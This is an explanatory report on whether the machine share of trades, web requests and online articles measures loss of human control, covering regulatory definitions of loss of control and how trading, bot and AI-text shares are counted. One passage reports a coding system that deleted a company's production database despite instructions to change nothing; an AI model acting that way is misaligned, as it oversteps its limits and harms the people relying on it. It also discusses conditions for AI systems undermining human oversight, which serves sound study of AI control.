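# Algorithmic Trading, Bot Traffic and Machine-Written Text as Indicators of AI Control

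## What a share of activity says and what control means

The simplest way to describe how far automation has gone is to calculate what fraction of trades, web requests or articles in a given period came from machines. News outlets, security firms and marketing agencies publish such fractions, and readers often take them as a measure of how much control people still have over markets, the web and published writing. Whether they can measure that depends on what control means.

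In algorithmic trading, a computer decides at least some features of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Such trading makes up more than half of the trading volume in US shares, according to Davey's *The Financial World of AI* (2017). Bots are programs that send requests to websites without a person making each request. They produced more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026). The marketing agency Graphite estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that about half of newly published English-language articles are mostly machine-written.

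### How people read the shares

The alarmed view that machines have taken over the stock market is more than a decade old. In 2014, Elmer-DeWitt's *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next* repeated a viral video's claim that the stock market "is no longer a human endeavor". By 2017 the idea was common in financial headlines. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI hasn’t taken over the financial markets. Yet* (2019) cites several of them and cautions that the full story is more nuanced. Bloomberg wrote in June 2017 that the US stock market belonged to bots. Twenty-five days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had written that Wall Street was run by quants, the mathematicians and programmers who design trading models. The two articles described much the same shift but disagreed about whether to credit the machines or the people who design them, and trading statistics cannot settle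 that disagreement.

The Economist's *The rise of the financial machines* (2019) argued that machines were taking control of investing, including monitoring the economy and allocating capital. It reported that funds run by computers accounted for 60% of trading activity, but the same sentence describes those computers as following "rules set by humans". The article also warns that computer-run funds might vote their shares in pursuit of some narrow aim, though it grants that people could override them. Its more worrying observation is that newer programs were writing their own investing rules in ways their owners only partly understood, but it gives no figure for those programs.

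A 2019 essay in The Conversation argues that people have let algorithms take over their decisions. It cites a figure of 85% for currency trading done "by algorithms alone" and warns of "technological domination". Its opening example is a biology textbook whose price on Amazon rose above $23 million because two pricing programs kept reacting to each other, until somebody noticed and corrected it. The author also concedes that people reconfigure the algorithms each time the system fails, but describes this as a sad remnant of a job. Yet the power to reconfigure a system after it fails is a large part of controlling it.

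The same essay has a better argument, about how programs interact. In the flash crash of 2010, US share prices fell by nearly 9% within minutes. According to the essay, no program had a bug; the fall came from many programs responding to one another, so nobody chose it. People can lose control of an outcome this way, at least for a while. The argument requires enough programs reacting quickly to each other to move the price, but it does not depend on the 85% figure.

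Imperva, which sells bot protection and so has a commercial interest in how customers see bots, announced in 2026 that the internet is no longer human. It warned that companies share their systems with automated agents that they "neither fully understand nor control". In the same text, it describes these agents as acting for users and the attackers behind malicious bots as seeking money. So "uncontrolled" here means that the website's owner does not control the visitor. A shopper who sends an agent to compare prices does direct it, and a thief who runs a bot against a bank's login page may direct it very well. The bank has a serious problem, but any control it has lost has gone to the thief rather than the bot. Anyone who claims that control has been lost needs to specify who had it and who has it now.

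A calmer interpretation of the same facts is that a high machine share is nothing to fear, and may even be reassuring, because machines have done much of the trading for over a decade and no takeover has followed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more developed argument, which Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises. The Industrial Revolution moved workers from manual labour to supervising machines, and they expect AI to do something similar, with more and more human work consisting of specifying tasks, monitoring, auditing and stepping in. They cite audits, failsafes and circuit breakers (rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far) as grounds for confidence. Their argument is stronger than the observation that nothing terrible has happened yet, because it relies on specific arrangements that keep people in charge, and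 anyone can check whether those arrangements work.

Some reassurances about AI control rest only on the share of text that machines write. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reported that the machine-written share of new articles had stayed near 50% for more than a year and concluded that the "feared takeover" had not materialised. Graphite had published the same data under a less reassuring headline, which said that AI now writes as many articles as humans do. Both headlines treat 50% as the threshold that matters. By Axios' reasoning, a rise to 70% would have been a takeover even if it had happened only because marketing departments commissioned more machine-written articles.

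### Activity share and control share

The *activity share* is the fraction of counted actions that machines carry out. If machines place 60 of every 100 orders, their activity share is 60%. The *control share* is the fraction of influence over outcomes that a party holds through setting goals, changing them or stopping the activity. The party may be a person, a firm, a regulator or, in principle, a machine. Anyone with a complete log can calculate an activity share once people agree on what counts as one action. Logs do not record influence, so estimating a control share requires asking what would have happened if somebody had wanted something different.

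Control in this sense consists of three abilities:

1. setting the goal, that is, deciding what the activity is for;
2. changing the outcome by changing the instruction;
3. stopping the activity or undoing what it has done.

A party can have some of these without the others. The owner of a program may be able to switch it off at any moment but not know what instruction would change its behavior. A publisher can direct a writing program closely but be unable to recall an article that other sites have copied.

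A system's share of activity does not show how much control people have over it. For example, a lift may make every trip in a building, which gives it an activity share of 100%, while its passengers choose every floor. They set the goal by pressing a button, can change the outcome by pressing another, and can stop the car with a switch. The lift has a little discretion, meaning choices that a system makes for itself within its instructions. It may collect someone on the fourth floor before it takes the others down to the first. If the buttons and the stop switch fail, and the car travels wherever its control unit happens to send it, the activity share is still 100%, but the passengers have no control.

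### What official texts count as loss of control

The three abilities are close to the wording of current regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. It defines the risk of loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model means setting its goal, and shutting it down means stopping it. Modifying it is somewhat broader than changing an instruction, since a developer can also alter the model itself. The definition doesn't include undoing, but elsewhere the chapter lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk.

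*Loss of control* can therefore mean a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or stop a system. A stop button that works only half the time does not give its owner control, even if the system is working well today. The EU chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which most trading programs and web crawlers are not, but the abilities it names apply to any machine that acts on instructions.

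Other texts define loss of control more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) limits it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared the EU definition with the report's 2025 edition and showed that the two differ widely. In one of its cases, a coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The EU wording arguably covers this case, because the user had failed to direct the system. The 2025 report's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", does not, because people regained control easily. Stix and colleagues noted that this wording left it unclear whether a case would qualify if recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording includes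 such cases.

There is no agreed threshold for loss of control, so a writer who says that people have lost control of the markets should specify which threshold they mean. The claim could be true under the EU wording for a few minutes during a market disruption, but it would be extraordinary under the Safety Report's wording for any existing market. None of the definitions that Stix and colleagues quote, from legislators, research institutes and international panels, includes how much of an activity machines perform.

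The volume of AI activity is relevant to one idea in this literature, passive loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss, in which broad adoption leaves people too reliant on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. The report concentrates on the active kind, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts both under one definition and speaks of "passively ceding control". People can hardly become over-reliant on machines that do very little, so a high activity share is a reason to check for passive loss. But even a share of 80% doesn't show whether it has occurred, because that depends on whether people still know how to direct the system and could manage if they stopped it.

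The share also gives some information about opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, as one condition for active loss of control, a deployment environment in which systems have access to important infrastructure and permission to act there, for instance to initiate financial transactions. Where machines place most of the orders, somebody has evidently given them that permission. But the report requires two further conditions, the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use that capability, and a count of orders measures neither.

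### The inference and its assumptions

The alarmed headlines rest on the reasoning that if machines do x% of the activity, they hold about x% of the control. Few writers state this outright. More often they imply it with a verb, as in a headline on the World Economic Forum's list about "machines that control 80%" of the US stock market. Davey, in a piece for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, said that algorithms manage over half of trading volume, then forecast that AI will "continue to assume control" over financial decisions. The word "continue" implies that this share of volume is control machines already have.

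A share of activity can indicate control only if each action counts equally. Graphite drew its 55,400 web addresses at random and deliberately did not filter them by traffic, so an article that nobody opened counts as much as one with a million readers. This is a sensible way to find out what people publish, but a poor way to find out what they read. Graphite suspects that machine-written articles attract fewer visits, but has not measured this.

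Inferring control from a share of activity also requires that whatever performed the action chose it. The funds behind the 60% figure in The Economist don't meet this condition because, according to the article, people wrote their rules. Choice is also a matter of degree. A program that picks which company's shares to buy chooses much more than one that picks only the second at which to buy them, but each purchase counts as one trade.

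Finally, control requires that nobody else can reverse the action. Pricing programs set the textbook's $23 million price with no person involved, but that price stood only until a person changed it. If every buyer and seller had been forced to accept the programs' prices, the same pricing activity would have amounted to far more control.

Invented numbers show how much the assumptions matter. If machines carry out 60 of 100 actions, and each human action affects the outcome twice as much as a machine action, machines account for 60 parts out of 140, or 43%, of the total effect. If human instructions had already settled nine-tenths of what each machine action did, the machines' own choices account for about 4%. A low share of activity doesn't rule out a high degree of control. A program that makes only 5 of 100 decisions, each with fifty times the effect of a human one, accounts for 250 parts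 out of 345, or 72%, and all of that is control if nobody instructs the program or can overrule it.

The reassuring interpretation has to meet the same standard. Ten years of heavy automation without a takeover are evidence about the systems of those years, given the discretion they had and the means people had to stop them. That evidence applies to newer systems only as far as those two conditions stay the same. The Economist describes programs that write their own investing rules, and Imperva describes agents that carry out whole workflows for their users. Both have more discretion than a program that splits a large order into small ones. They could replace the older software without changing the automated share of activity, as long as they made the same number of trades and requests.

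## How the algorithmic share of trading is counted

Algorithmic trading, high-frequency trading and trading by machine-learning systems are different categories, though news reports often treat them as one. Algorithmic trading is the broadest. High-frequency trading is the part of it that relies on very high speed, many orders and very short holding times. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. They can trade at any speed, even once a month, and a high-frequency firm may not use them.

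### What makes a trade algorithmic

MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it once it is in the market. The definition excludes programs that only choose which exchange to send an order to and those that only handle the paperwork after a trade.

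The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued non-binding guidance in February 2026 because national supervisors had applied the rules on algorithmic trading in different ways. *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how to class trading in which a person and a program share the work. According to ESMA, trading is algorithmic if a program set the price or the quantity, even if a trader approved every order before it went to the exchange, as many firms require.

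ESMA does not count a trade as algorithmic if a program only gives advice, for example by alerting a trader to an investment opportunity, and the trader then enters the order by hand. If a fund manager decides without any computer to buy a million shares, and a program then splits the purchase into small orders, the trade does count. So the legal test can include trades that a program influenced very little and leave out trades that it influenced a great deal. This is reasonable for rules meant to address the risk of faulty orders reaching the market, but a share of trading based on this test includes many trades that people chose and approved.

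ESMA says that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays". It gives no percentage, and the statement is unsurprising under such a broad definition of algorithmic trading. The briefing lists machine-learning strategies alongside ordinary quantitative models as ways of generating orders. A separate test in the EU's AI Act determines whether a trading system is also an AI system. The market shares below do not separate programs that learn from programs that follow fixed rules, so they do not measure how much trading is done by AI in the current sense of the word.

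MiFID II adds three conditions for high-frequency trading. The firm must use infrastructure that minimises delay, such as *colocation*, which means placing its computers next to the exchange's. Its system must start, generate, route or execute individual orders without human intervention. The firm must also send orders, quotes or cancellations at a high rate during the day.

### Counting by firm and by behaviour

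Exchange records do not show which orders meet a legal definition, so researchers need a practical rule to identify them. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, ESMA economists Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) tested how much the choice of rule matters. They collected data on 100 shares from nine EU countries, traded on 12 venues in May 2013. The data covered about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, which include new, changed and cancelled orders.

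The researchers first drew up a list of firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, using company websites, newspaper articles, industry events and some conversations with supervisors. The list contained 20 of the 394 groups in the data. They counted all trades by the listed firms, and only those, as high-frequency. This method leaves out high-speed trading by investment banks and includes any slower trading by the listed firms.

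They also classed firms by how they handled their orders. If the fastest 10% of a firm's changes and cancellations in a particular share came within 100 milliseconds, all of the firm's trading in that share counted as high-frequency. A firm could therefore be a high-frequency trader in one share and not in another. The two rules gave very different results on the same data:

| What was counted | Share by type of firm | Share by order lifetime |
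|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Investment banks account for most of the gap between 24% and 43%. They handled 61% of the value traded, and the lifetime rule classed about a third of that as high-frequency. The percentages also rise from the top of the table to the bottom, because high-frequency traders make smaller trades than others and send more orders for each trade they complete. Their share of activity in the same stocks in the same month can therefore be reported as 24% of the value traded or 76% of the orders sent.

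Bouveret and colleagues treat 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound for the high-frequency share of value traded. They doubt the higher figure because a bank may have both a fast trading desk and a slower one that works for clients, and the lifetime rule counts both. Data from auctions, in which an exchange matches many orders at a single price, support this doubt. The listed high-frequency firms accounted for only 3% of the value traded in auctions, probably because they prefer to have sold off their positions by the closing auction. The lifetime rule put the high-frequency share of auctions at 32%, which is hard to explain unless it included much slower trading as well.

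The estimate also depends on the choice of a 100-millisecond limit. The high-frequency share of value traded fell to 37% with a limit of 50 milliseconds and rose to 60% with a limit of 500 milliseconds. The list of firms has a different weakness, because a count of members misses any high-frequency firm that trades through another firm's membership. On the Spanish exchange, none of the listed firms was a direct member, so their measured share was zero, while the lifetime rule gave 32%.

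Other rules for identifying high-frequency traders can misclassify firms. Firms that used colocation accounted for about 75% of value traded, but banks made up a larger part of these firms than high-frequency traders did, and brokers use colocation to serve ordinary clients. Some regulators look at how many orders a firm sends for each trade, but a program that revises its orders every ten minutes can look like a high-frequency trader if few of those orders lead to a trade. Researchers have also looked for firms that trade a lot but keep their holdings close to zero. This works well for firms that constantly offer to buy and sell, but it can miss fast traders with other strategies.

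### Estimates for US shares

The best-known percentages for US shares date from around 2010 and rest on loose definitions. That year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, asked for public comment on high-frequency trading in its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure*. Opening remarks at an SEC roundtable that June repeated the release's point that the term was "relatively undefined". The SEC cited other people's estimates rather than its own count. These estimates varied widely, but some put high-frequency traders' share at 50% or more of total volume.

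The popular figure of 70% to 80% seems to date from about 2009, when the consultancy TABB Group estimated that high-frequency firms accounted for 73% of US share volume. Later writers have applied similar numbers to algorithmic trading in general. Even if the estimate was accurate, it covered only one kind of firm in an unusually turbulent period, so it can't support a claim about all algorithmic trading today.

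### Tagging each order

Researchers can count automated orders directly if each order carries a tag showing whether a person or an automated system entered it. US futures markets have such data. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now, and it may be based on corn, oil, a currency or an index of share prices. Even a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, trades in a separate market from the shares themselves, and the proportion of automated trading may differ between the two.

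The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets. Two of its economists, Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, used transaction records from CME, a large futures exchange, for November 2012 to October 2018. They divided the period into three spans of two years. Automation rose in almost all contracts during the first span, and it rose in every major product group between the second and the third:

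| Product group | Automated, Nov 2014–Oct 2016 | Automated, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

The remaining volume is orders that people entered on the electronic platform and trades made off it, either in trading pits or by private negotiation. The automated share of volume varied widely by product. In the later period, it was 88.6% in Japanese yen futures but only 22.9% in dairy products. Coal and electricity futures had practically no automated volume because they were traded off the platform.

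The automated share of trading can rise while automated volume falls. In S&P 500 futures, the automated share rose from 70.3% to 72.9%, but total volume fell from 891 million contracts to 795 million. Multiplying share by total volume gives a fall in automated volume from about 626 million contracts to about 580 million. In Nasdaq-100 futures, the automated share fell from 77.1% to 74.0%, while automated volume rose from about 103 million contracts to about 130 million. The S&P 500 averages also obscure a change of direction, since Haynes and Roberts observed a significant decrease in machine-to-machine trading in this contract during the last two years of their data.

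A small number of accounts produced most of the automated volume. Haynes and Roberts called an account large on any day when it contributed at least 0.5% of a contract's volume. In S&P 500 futures, 424 accounts met this threshold at some point in the last two years, and their automated orders on those days made up 52.7% of all volume. More than 115,000 accounts counted as small at some point. Automation was common among them too, with automated orders from small accounts making up 20.2% of all volume and manual orders 22.7%.

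The tag records only how an order entered the market. A bank employee who decides to sell euros and hands the job to a program produces automated orders, and so does a program that makes the decision itself. Another CFTC study, covering 30 futures contracts from 2013 to 2018, found that the percentage of automatically placed orders had risen in all commodity futures markets (CFTC, 2019). The press sometimes took automated orders to mean that no person was involved. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reported that 91% of currency futures trading was now done "with nary a human involved".

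### Every trade has two sides

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, and either may use a program. The CFTC's percentages count each side separately, so if a program buys one contract from a person, half of that volume is automated. Counting whole trades instead can give a much higher or much lower percentage.

Suppose that 74% of the sides of trades are automated and that buyers and sellers are matched at random. The chance that both sides of a trade are automated is 0.74 × 0.74, or about 55%, and the chance that both are manual is 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7%. The remaining trades, about 38%, have a machine on one side and a person on the other. Machines therefore take part in about 93% of trades.

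The actual pairings in the last two years of the CFTC data come close to this calculation:

| Market and automated share of sides | Machines on both sides | On one side | On neither | On at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing, 74% | 54.8% | 38.5% | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| Nasdaq-100 futures, 74.0% | 54.4% | 39.1% | 5.8% | 93.5% |
| S&P 500 futures, 72.9% | 55.3% | 35.1% | 8.9% | 90.4% |
| Corn futures, 52.5% | 29.0% | 46.9% | 20.4% | 75.9% |

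The rows for actual markets add up to slightly less than 100% because some trades took place off the electronic platform. In Nasdaq-100 futures, machines placed 74% of the orders behind trades, were on both sides of 54% of trades, and were on at least one side of 94%. Manual orders were on at least one side of 45% of trades. In corn, the machine share can be 29%, 52% or 76%, depending on the measure. Comparisons between markets or years are valid only if both percentages count the same thing.

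In S&P 500 futures, people traded with people somewhat more often than random pairing would predict. Most of the difference comes from *spread trades*, in which a trader buys the future for one expiry date and sells it for another, often to extend a position that is about to expire. Automated systems handled 77% of ordinary volume but only 32% of spread volume. Spread orders in this market are matched with other spread orders, so manual orders meet each other more often there. If pairing were random within each kind of trade, about 8.5% of all trades would have people on both sides, close to the actual 8.9%.

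### How long traders hold what they buy

Haynes and Roberts also used the CFTC data to measure how quickly traders reverse their positions. They calculated how much of large accounts' buying and selling cancelled out within a given time. For example, if an account buys 100 contracts and sells 80 of them the same day, 80 of its purchases have cancelled out.

In S&P 500 futures, automated trading that cancelled out within a day made up 90.8% of large accounts' total volume, and automated trading that cancelled out within one minute made up 65.4%. For manual trading, the figures were 3.5% and 1.3%, partly because people placed only about 7% of large accounts' volume. As a share of each group's own volume, roughly 97% of automated trading and half of manual trading cancelled out within the day, and about 70% of automated trading and 19% of manual trading did so within one minute.

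The difference was smaller in corn. Automated trading that cancelled out within a day made up 53.8% of large accounts' volume, compared with 22.1% for manual trading. For trading that cancelled out within a minute, the shares were only 20.5% and 3.4%. Haynes and Roberts conclude that automated participants trade mainly within the day, while manual firms more often hold positions overnight.

Automated orders also waited less time for a match, but speed alone would not reliably identify them. In S&P 500 futures, automated orders matched within a tenth of a second made up 10.2% of volume, and manual orders matched that quickly made up 0.5%. A manual order can match this quickly because a fast program can accept it as soon as a person posts it.

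### Figures from 2025

More recent figures for US shares come from Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025*, a survey based on interviews with 253 *buy-side* traders in North America between January and June 2025. Buy-side traders work for institutions that invest money, such as fund managers. Those interviewed sent nearly 40% of their trading through algorithms and expected further growth.

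Greenwich asked institutional investors how they handle their own trades, whereas the older estimates of 50% or more covered only firms that trade at high speed for their own profit. The difference between the numbers therefore isn't evidence that automation has fallen. Investors also may not count an order as algorithmic trading when they give it to a broker who then uses an algorithm, though ESMA's broad test would include it.

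Greenwich's number is not an official figure for the algorithmic share of US trading either. The SEC's remark about 50% is more than sixteen years old, and Haynes and Roberts's data cover futures and end in October 2018. None of these sources shows what percentage of US stock trading is algorithmic in 2026, and a precise current percentage doesn't deserve much trust unless it comes from a named source with a stated method.

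Greenwich also reports that 36% of buy-side trading desks used an *algo wheel* in 2025, up four percentage points from the year before. An algo wheel is a system that allocates orders among brokers' algorithms, a choice that a trader would otherwise make for each order. A desk that starts using one hands another decision to a program, but the share of its trading that goes through algorithms can stay the same.

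## How the machine share of web traffic and online text is counted

Unlike orders on US futures exchanges, web requests and published articles carry no tag that shows whether they came from a person or a program. Anyone measuring the machine share has to infer the source from indirect signs. The resulting percentages depend on how accurate these inferences are and on what people choose to count.

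### How companies tell bots from people

A web request is a message sent to a server to get something, such as a page, a picture or a price. When a person opens a page, the browser first requests the page itself, which is an HTML file, and then the pictures, fonts and scripts that go with it. A program can send the same requests without a browser or a person.

Some bots are easy to recognise. Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine and for AI training, sends its name with each request, and websites can check the name against the network address. Operators of malicious bots usually disguise them. In 2025, malicious bots sent 41% of their traffic under the Chrome browser's name, according to Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026). The 53% figure publicised by Imperva, which Thales owns, comes from the same report.

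Companies find disguised bots by combining many weak signs. Thales advertises software that examines more than 700 features of a visit, including the visitor's behaviour and type of connection. Cloudflare, whose network sits between millions of websites and their visitors, gives each request a score from 1 to 99. According to Cloudflare's *Bot signals*, a score of 1 means the company is quite certain a bot sent the request, scores from 2 to 29 mean "likely automated", and scores from 30 to 99 mean "likely human".

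Cloudflare's public statistics service, Radar, uses ranges of this score to classify traffic as likely automated or likely human, according to Cloudflare's *Bot classes*. If the cutoff is 30, Radar counts a request that scores 29 as automated and one that scores 30 as human, although the evidence about the two is almost the same.

Traffic can be misclassified in both directions. A bot may look like a person if its operator routes its requests through home internet connections, and a person may be hard to recognise if they use a privacy service that hides their IP address. Thales describes both problems but gives no error rate for its 53% figure.

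AI agents that browse for a user make classification even harder. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) describes Muse, a personal agent from Meta that runs its own browser on a remote computer. In a sample of Muse's traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks, as bot traffic often does. But the traffic rose and fell over the day as it would if people were using the agent, rather than on a crawler's schedule. These requests count as automated because a program sends them, even when a person has just asked for the page.

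A company's reported bot share can also change when the company changes what it counts as a bot. Bots made an average of 35.2% of requests on Cloudflare's network during the first 23 days of September 2026 and 39.6% during the last week. *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), an analysis of Radar data by TechnologyChecker, a company that surveys business websites, found that the jump came on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Bot operators in three countries are unlikely to have changed their habits overnight, so TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classes as automated.

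Cloudflare had not marked any event on that date, but it had relabelled some of its older data on AI crawling. The relabelling raised the share of AI crawling attributed to model training in August from 40% to 48%, though the crawling itself had not changed.

### What Thales counts

Thales measures traffic to the websites and interfaces it protects, apparently by counting requests. It classed 53% of this traffic in 2025 as bots and 47% as human. "Bad" bots, such as programs that try stolen passwords, made up 40% of all traffic, and benign bots, such as search engine and AI crawlers, made up 13%. Companies with a bot problem have more reason to buy bot protection, so these websites are not typical.

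The report also gives figures for earlier years. People produced 54% of the traffic in 2015, which leaves 46% for bots. A selection of the later years shows how the mix changed:

| Year | All bots | Bad bots | Benign bots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39% | 20% | 19% | 61% |
| 2019 | 37% | 24% | 13% | 63% |
| 2022 | 47% | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| 2024 | 51% | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| 2025 | 53% | 40% | 13% | 47% |

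In Thales' figures, the human share of web traffic rose from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019 before it fell, although Thales describes human traffic as "on a steady decline year on year". Bots already made up nearly half of traffic in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Benign bots made up the same share of traffic in 2019 and 2025, so the whole increase in bot traffic's share between those years came from bots that Thales calls bad. Thales counts AI crawlers as benign, so they can explain little of that increase, although nearly 9% of their sessions set off its rules for bad bots.

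The bot share also differs between industries. In 2025, people produced 73% of the traffic to gambling sites but only 16% of the traffic to entertainment and arts sites, where benign bots alone produced 55%. If Thales gained many entertainment customers and lost many gambling ones, the overall bot share it reports would rise even if nothing changed on any site. Readers therefore can't tell from the series whether the web changed or the company's customer list did.

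Thales reports a 12.5-fold rise in AI-driven attacks, from 2 million blocked requests a day to 25 million. It notes in a footnote that "AI bot coverage expanded in 2025", meaning that it could recognise more AI bots. Some of the rise may therefore come from bots that were already active in 2024 but weren't recognised, and Thales doesn't say how much.

The new total is also small compared with the rest of the bot traffic. A rate of 25 million a day comes to about 9 billion AI-driven requests blocked in the year. Thales reports blocking 17.2 trillion bot requests, so the AI-driven ones made up about 0.05% if both numbers count the same kind of request.

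Of the AI traffic that Thales could identify, 85% came from crawlers, which collect pages chiefly for training, and 15% from fetchers, which retrieve a page in response to a user's prompt. Thales says that a much larger part of AI-driven automation goes unverified because attackers can run models that don't identify themselves. This is plausible, but Thales doesn't estimate how large that part is.

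### Cloudflare's two percentages

In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken people online. He posted data showing that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). On 30 September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) said that more than half the traffic reaching sites on its network was automated. But according to TechnologyChecker, Cloudflare Radar showed bots making only 35.5% of all requests from July to September.

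The percentages differ because they are shares of different totals. Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* gives bots' share of requests for HTML pages, while its *Bot vs. Human* gives their share of all requests, including those for pictures and scripts. A person's browser usually needs these extra files, but a bot that collects text often doesn't. In a Hacker News discussion that June, a reader was puzzled to find a bot majority on one Radar page and 65.9% humans on another.

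| Source and period | Unit | Bot share |
|---|---|---|
| Thales, 2025 | Traffic to sites it protects | 53% |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for HTML pages | 57.4% |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | All requests | 34.8% |
| Cloudflare, July to September 2026 | All requests | 35.5% |

The two figures for June are compatible if people's browsers made about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots did. This is a rough estimate, since Prince's figure is from early June and the other covers the whole month.

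Cloudflare's earlier data cast doubt on Prince's claim that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) divided requests for HTML pages among people, AI bots, other bots and Googlebot. At the start of 2025, non-AI bots made half of these requests, seven percentage points more than people did. People therefore made about 43% and all bots together about 57%, almost exactly Prince's figure. By 2 December, the human share had risen to 47%, but bots still made most of the requests. Unless Cloudflare changed its method in between, bots were ahead on this measure well before June 2026.

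The rise looked sudden partly because of a careless comparison. FlowingData's *bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared the new bot majority with a bot share of 30% nine months earlier. The new majority covers only HTML pages, while the 30% matches Radar's figure for all requests in the third quarter of 2025. Across all requests, the bot share rose from 30.1% to 35.5% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, a substantial increase that still leaves bots in the minority.

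The FlowingData post also attributes the growth mostly to AI bots. In 2025, AI bots other than Googlebot made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests. Googlebot, which crawls for both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. Most bot requests came from other programs. As in Thales' data, most AI crawling was for training, though visits prompted by chatbot users grew more than 15-fold during the year. If such visits keep growing, the AI share could change quickly.

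Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) goes further than the company's data when it says that over 50% of traffic "on the Internet" is non-human. Cloudflare sees only traffic to its customers' sites. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells website owners tools to identify bots, block them or charge them for access.

The bot share also varies by the country requests come from. In June 2026, bots made 77% of requests from Singapore, 49% from the United States and 12% from Mexico. TechnologyChecker explains that Singapore hosts many data centres, where bots run, while Mexico's traffic comes mostly from people on phones. An American company's bot can run on a computer in Singapore, so these percentages are weak evidence of who operates the bots.

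A third network, run by the bot-protection company DataDome, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents in the third quarter of 2026, up 41.5% from the previous quarter. Help Net Security, which reported the figures, used the term "AI agent" to include crawlers, and two Meta crawlers made about half of the requests. The figure is a count, so it can't be compared directly with the shares from Thales (53%) and Cloudflare (57.4%). Cloudflare handled an average of 81 million requests of all kinds per second in 2025, according to Belson, or 25 billion about every five minutes.

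### Requests, pages and bytes

The machine share of web traffic can vary greatly depending on whether requests or bytes are counted. Suppose a bot makes 10,000 requests in an evening and receives 50 kilobytes each time, or 500 megabytes in all, while a person watches a 3-gigabyte film that the player fetches in 1,500 pieces. The bot has made 87% of the requests (10,000 of 11,500) but received only 14% of the data (0.5 of 3.5 gigabytes).

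If each of the bot's requests was for an HTML page and the person opened only one page to start the film, the bot's share of page requests is 99.99%. Its share of visitors is 50%, since there is one bot and one person. All four percentages are correct, and someone writing about "traffic" could use any of them. Radar's overview page uses bytes to show how traffic is distributed around the world and page requests to show the bot share.

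The number of requests a task produces can also depend on whether a person or an agent does it. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, Sandi Besen, who leads AI research work at the company, says a research agent may run about 20 searches when a person asks it to look something up. If the person had searched once by hand, there would have been one human request instead of 20 automated ones.

Her colleague Rynne Whitnah adds that some human reading isn't counted. Google stores copies of certain web pages and shows them to readers, so the original website doesn't receive a request. She thinks this lowers the measured human share. She describes the recent change as "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

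### New articles and existing pages

Estimates of machine-written text vary even more than estimates of bot traffic. A Graphite study in May 2026 and a Pew Research Center study in August both took English-language pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Graphite estimated that 49.9% of new articles were mostly machine-written. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages.

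Graphite looked only at articles, including those written as lists. Each of its 55,400 pages had at least 100 words, a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026, and a hidden label that identifies the page as an article to search engines and other software. Graphite ran every article through three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. For each quarter, it calculated the share of articles that each detector classed as mostly machine-written, then averaged the three shares.

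The machine-written share of articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 48% within two years. It then stayed close to 50% from the first quarter of 2025, when it was 49.6%, to the first quarter of 2026, when it was 49.9%. Graphite suggests that growth stopped because publishers found that machine-written articles did badly in search results, but it did not ask publishers whether this was the reason.

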